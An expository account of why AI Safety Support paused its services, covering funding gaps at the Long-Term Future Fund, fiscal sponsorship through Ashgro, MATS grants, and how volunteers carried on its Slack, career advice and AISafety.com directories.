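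The Future Fund may not have paid the grant in full. Its money came from FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The forum entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* counts the grant as received by July 2022, but cites only the Future Fund's list of grants and investments, and a funder can list a grant before paying all of it. Hepburn did not mention a missing payment when explaining the pause. The collapse hurt AISS either way, because it left many projects competing for money from the remaining funders.

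### Why Hepburn stopped

In the announcement, Hepburn wrote that lack of funding was only part of the reason for the decision and that offers of money would not change it. When a commenter asked for more of a postmortem, Hepburn confirmed both burnout and lack of funds. AISS had run out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on an application. By then Hepburn knew that even with full funding, someone else would have to be in charge the next time AISS needed a grant.

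Another commenter believed money was the whole reason, and added that people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. The two accounts overlap, since much of the burnout seems to have come from fundraising. In a later post about funders, Hepburn described losing sleep over the decision and worrying about when a follow-up email would seem pushy to the person who controlled Hepburn's job.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was in trouble too. According to its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund was spending about $1 million a month and had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July 2023. Unsure how much more it could raise, it put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard on hold. In August, EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, estimated that the fund could expect about $360,000 a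 month, including matching money from Open Philanthropy, but had good uses for $1 million. The fund's chair was also about to step down.

Hepburn learned only a few days after announcing the pause that the LTFF had delayed its decision because it was short of money. A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had spoken to someone who could personally have funded AISS for a year. This person hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided, and assumed that the fund had enough money and must have unknown concerns about AISS. Hepburn thought that being able to tell the potential donor the real reason would have helped both AISS and the LTFF.

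The donor's reasoning was sensible if the fund had plenty of money, and nobody had told the donor that it didn't. Hepburn also concluded that AISS had met the LTFF's usual standard, because the fund would otherwise have rejected it already. That fits the fund's policy, but the hold covered only the weaker grants above that standard, so the managers were probably not very excited about AISS. A prompt explanation might still have given AISS another year and time to look for a new leader, though Hepburn probably would not have stayed much longer than that.

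Hepburn later argued that certainty matters more to applicants than speed. Someone who expects a decision in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than someone who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. The Long-Term Future Fund reported a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but an average doesn't help applicants much, because half of them wait longer and on day 40 can't tell whether the answer will come tomorrow or in three months. One person who had applied in late April 2023 commented that two emails over four months had gone unanswered, and the fund apologised.

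Hepburn proposed fixed rounds with a decision date so generous that missing it would be embarrassing. After each round, the fund would publish how much applicants had asked for and how much it had paid out, to show the shortage. A commenter objected that rounds would be too slow for some of the most valuable grants, which need an answer very quickly, and too short for others that take a long time to assess. The LTFF had given up rounds in 2021. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, guessed that this had been a pretty big boost because it brought in good applicants whom other funders missed.

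Hepburn accepted that some people need money fast, but thought a separate fund should serve them. A smaller change would have been enough for AISS, since a fund can take applications all year and still tell everyone on hold that it is short of money.

The LTFF closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers explained that many other funders now make such grants, that the managers had other valuable work to do, and that unusual grants caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. Up to three-quarters of the remaining money will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that plans a funding round about every three months, which is closer to what Hepburn had asked for. The rest is a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund, which launched on 11 August, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026).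 EA Funds promises that the new fund will always be open and aim to respond "quickly and reliably".

### The charity and Ashgro

Hepburn paused the services that AISS ran itself. AISS operated through an Australian charity, AI Safety Support Ltd, which also provided fiscal sponsorship to several other projects, meaning that it received and administered grants for projects that had no legal entity of their own. Hepburn expected the pause to affect none of these projects.

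By far the largest sum on record was for MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which gives new researchers talks, workshops and a mentor. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022) lists a first payment to the charity of more than $1.5 million for the program's third cohort. A month before Hepburn's announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.2 million for the fourth cohort, and funding continued afterwards.

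| Date of award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | Third MATS cohort |
| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | Fourth MATS cohort |
| November 2023 | $732,631 | MATS Winter 2023–24 |
| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | MATS program |
| October 2024 | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and scholars |

The last three awards total about $3.8 million (Open Philanthropy; Open Philanthropy, 2024; Good Ventures, *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*, 2024). That is nearly six times what AISS had planned to spend in 2022.

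AI Safety Support had millions of dollars in revenue but could not pay for a newsletter and some career calls, because funders had given the money for particular projects. Hepburn could not, for example, spend a grant for MATS on coaching calls. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd* (2026), a profile based on official Australian data, gives the charity's revenue as $154,000 in 2021, $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023, presumably in Australian dollars. It also reports that the charity passed on $4.7 million of the 2023 revenue as grants, almost all of it abroad, and ended the year with net assets of only $27,000.

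Hepburn's next project, Ashgro, specialises in this kind of sponsorship. It does the accounting, manages grants and expenses, and handles human resources for AI safety projects. It is a public charity in the United States, so it can receive money from funders that give only to such charities. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AI Safety Info, a question-and-answer site, credits Ashgro with making the site possible by working out how to pay a global team. Ashgro chose which testimonials to publish, but paying people in many countries is difficult for a small volunteer project.

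Ashgro typically charges each project it sponsors between 5% and 10% of the project's revenue, so its survival does not depend on one application, as AISS's had. Its income still depends indirectly on the same funders, since a project that loses its grant stops paying fees. AISafety.com now lists Ashgro in its *Founder Toolkit*, a page for people starting organisations.

### What users relied on, and what happened to the Slack and the calls

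Several people commented on the announcement. One had benefited from the fiscal sponsorship, free health coaching, newsletter and Slack, and had probably used other things without knowing they came from AISS. This person also called Lots of Links a favourite overview of the field. Another praised AISS for filling gaps that people in the field's inner circles hardly noticed, such as the need for someone friendly who could explain how the field worked. A third had hoped that AISS would be able to sponsor British work visas within a year or two, and was now less sure about moving there.

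The people who commented on the farewell post had often used several AISS services. Their experiences may not have been typical, because people who had found AISS useless had little reason to comment.

Someone asked whether the AI Alignment Slack, which Andrei Alexandru had created and AISS helped to run, would survive. According to the replies, it did not need to close because moderation had not been much of a burden, although moderation could be better and a new owner would be welcome. In 2026 AISafety.com's communities page, *In-person AI safety communities*, describes the Slack as "very active" and as the biggest online community for real-time discussion of AI safety. The site's home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, puts the membership in the thousands. That figure overstates participation, because people rarely leave a chat workspace when they lose interest, but the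 activity rating suggests that many members still talk. The Slack was the easiest service to keep going without a salary, since its members supply the conversation.

Career calls are harder, because each one takes up an adviser's time. One commenter on the announcement was excited that AI Safety Quest was taking over several of AISS's main duties in a grassroots form that could grow more easily. Its capacity depends on how many volunteers it has and how well they know the field. AISafety.com now has a page of advisers, which listed at least 14 when it opened. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also advertises free one-to-one advice in *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, but people have to apply for it. AISS had worked on the principle of "helping instead of vetting", according to CivicGraph. A beginner without an impressive application would do better to start with a group that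 takes the same approach.

### From aisafety.training to AISafety.com

Alignment Ecosystem Development, the volunteer group that had helped AISS with aisafety.training, kept the database running. It had also built or helped maintain about 15 other projects, including AI Safety Quest and the map of the field at aisafety.world.

In the year after the pause, the LTFF gave the group $99,330 through Ashgro. The grant paid for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time workers for a year, along with web domains, software and other costs (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). Bryce Robertson was already working on the projects full-time as a volunteer and wanted a paid role. The stipends totaled $66,000, or about $53,000 for a full-time year, modest pay for anyone who could work in the technology industry.

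The fund's managers disagreed about the grant. The one who investigated it strongly supported it, but two others who looked closely were not convinced that it met the fund's standard. They worried that the group was taking on too many projects, and that newcomers who discovered AI safety through a mediocre website might think less of the field. Oliver Habryka was not especially enthusiastic about any single project, but he had heard of many people whom the group had helped, and thought that good infrastructure often gives support that is hard to trace. The managers voted to approve the grant. The fund generally leaned towards supporting a project when one manager was very excited about it and the others were neutral.

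The worry about spreading too thin seems reasonable, and the group has since brought several of its lists together on AISafety.com. Søren Elverlin owned the site and paid for it, Melissa Samworth designed it, and Robertson and many volunteers worked on its resources. The map and the lists of communities, events, training programs and volunteer projects came from Alignment Ecosystem Development.

In May, Robertson (2024) announced in *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs* that the newsletters from aisafety.training and a sister site, aisafety.events, would also merge. The combined newsletter would normally have four parts: new events, new training programs, changes to dates already announced, and open calls.

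The 12 June issue of *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026) is short and has only the first two parts. The three events are an online seminar on automated oversight, a contest to build lie detectors for language models, with $50,000 in prizes, and a protest in San Francisco to press AI companies to commit to a conditional pause. The two training programs are a part-time course for American policy professionals, with applications closing on 28 June, and a three-month residency in Beijing, with applications closing on 30 June. Each entry gives the dates, the place and a couple of sentences on what the program involves and often whom it suits, so a reader can rule out most of them in a few seconds.

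The number of listings varies widely between issues. The 29 May issue had eight events and no training programs, while the next, on 5 June, had twelve programs. One, a reading course for newcomers, closed on 7 June, and another closed on 12 June. A monthly email would probably have missed both, and even weekly readers had just two days to enrol in the first. It helps more to know in advance that such programs exist. In 2026 AISafety.com split its combined page into separate ones for events and training programs, and added a list of recurring programs, which people can use to prepare months before the organisers announce dates. It also began to show how hard each program is to get into and what it costs or pays.

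The site's database of funders and the funding newsletter that draws on it also need constant upkeep. The LTFF, for example, had taken applications all year round and then closed.

Robertson has published a maintenance schedule. The team looks for new events and programs twice a week. Every two weeks it fills in dates that organisers had not yet announced, looks for changed deadlines, and checks which applications are open. It reviews most of the lists thoroughly every three months, and checks for broken links every month or every three months, depending on the list. Every six months it asks the owners of active volunteer projects for an update. The job listings update automatically. Robertson called the schedule a minimum, since the team also makes corrections whenever it hears of a change.

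AISafety.com runs about 100 searches a year just for new events and programs. Linsefors last updated Lots of Links in December 2024. The comparison is unfair to Linsefors, because AISafety.com has a core team and many volunteers, but it suggests how much work it takes to keep a directory current.

80,000 Hours put AISafety.com first among the overviews in its list of 67 resources, compiled from its advisers' most frequent recommendations, but the site still relies heavily on volunteers. The LTFF's grant covered one year of stipends, and the LTFF no longer exists. The people who took over from AISS will therefore have to keep finding new funders, which is the part of the job that wore Hepburn out.
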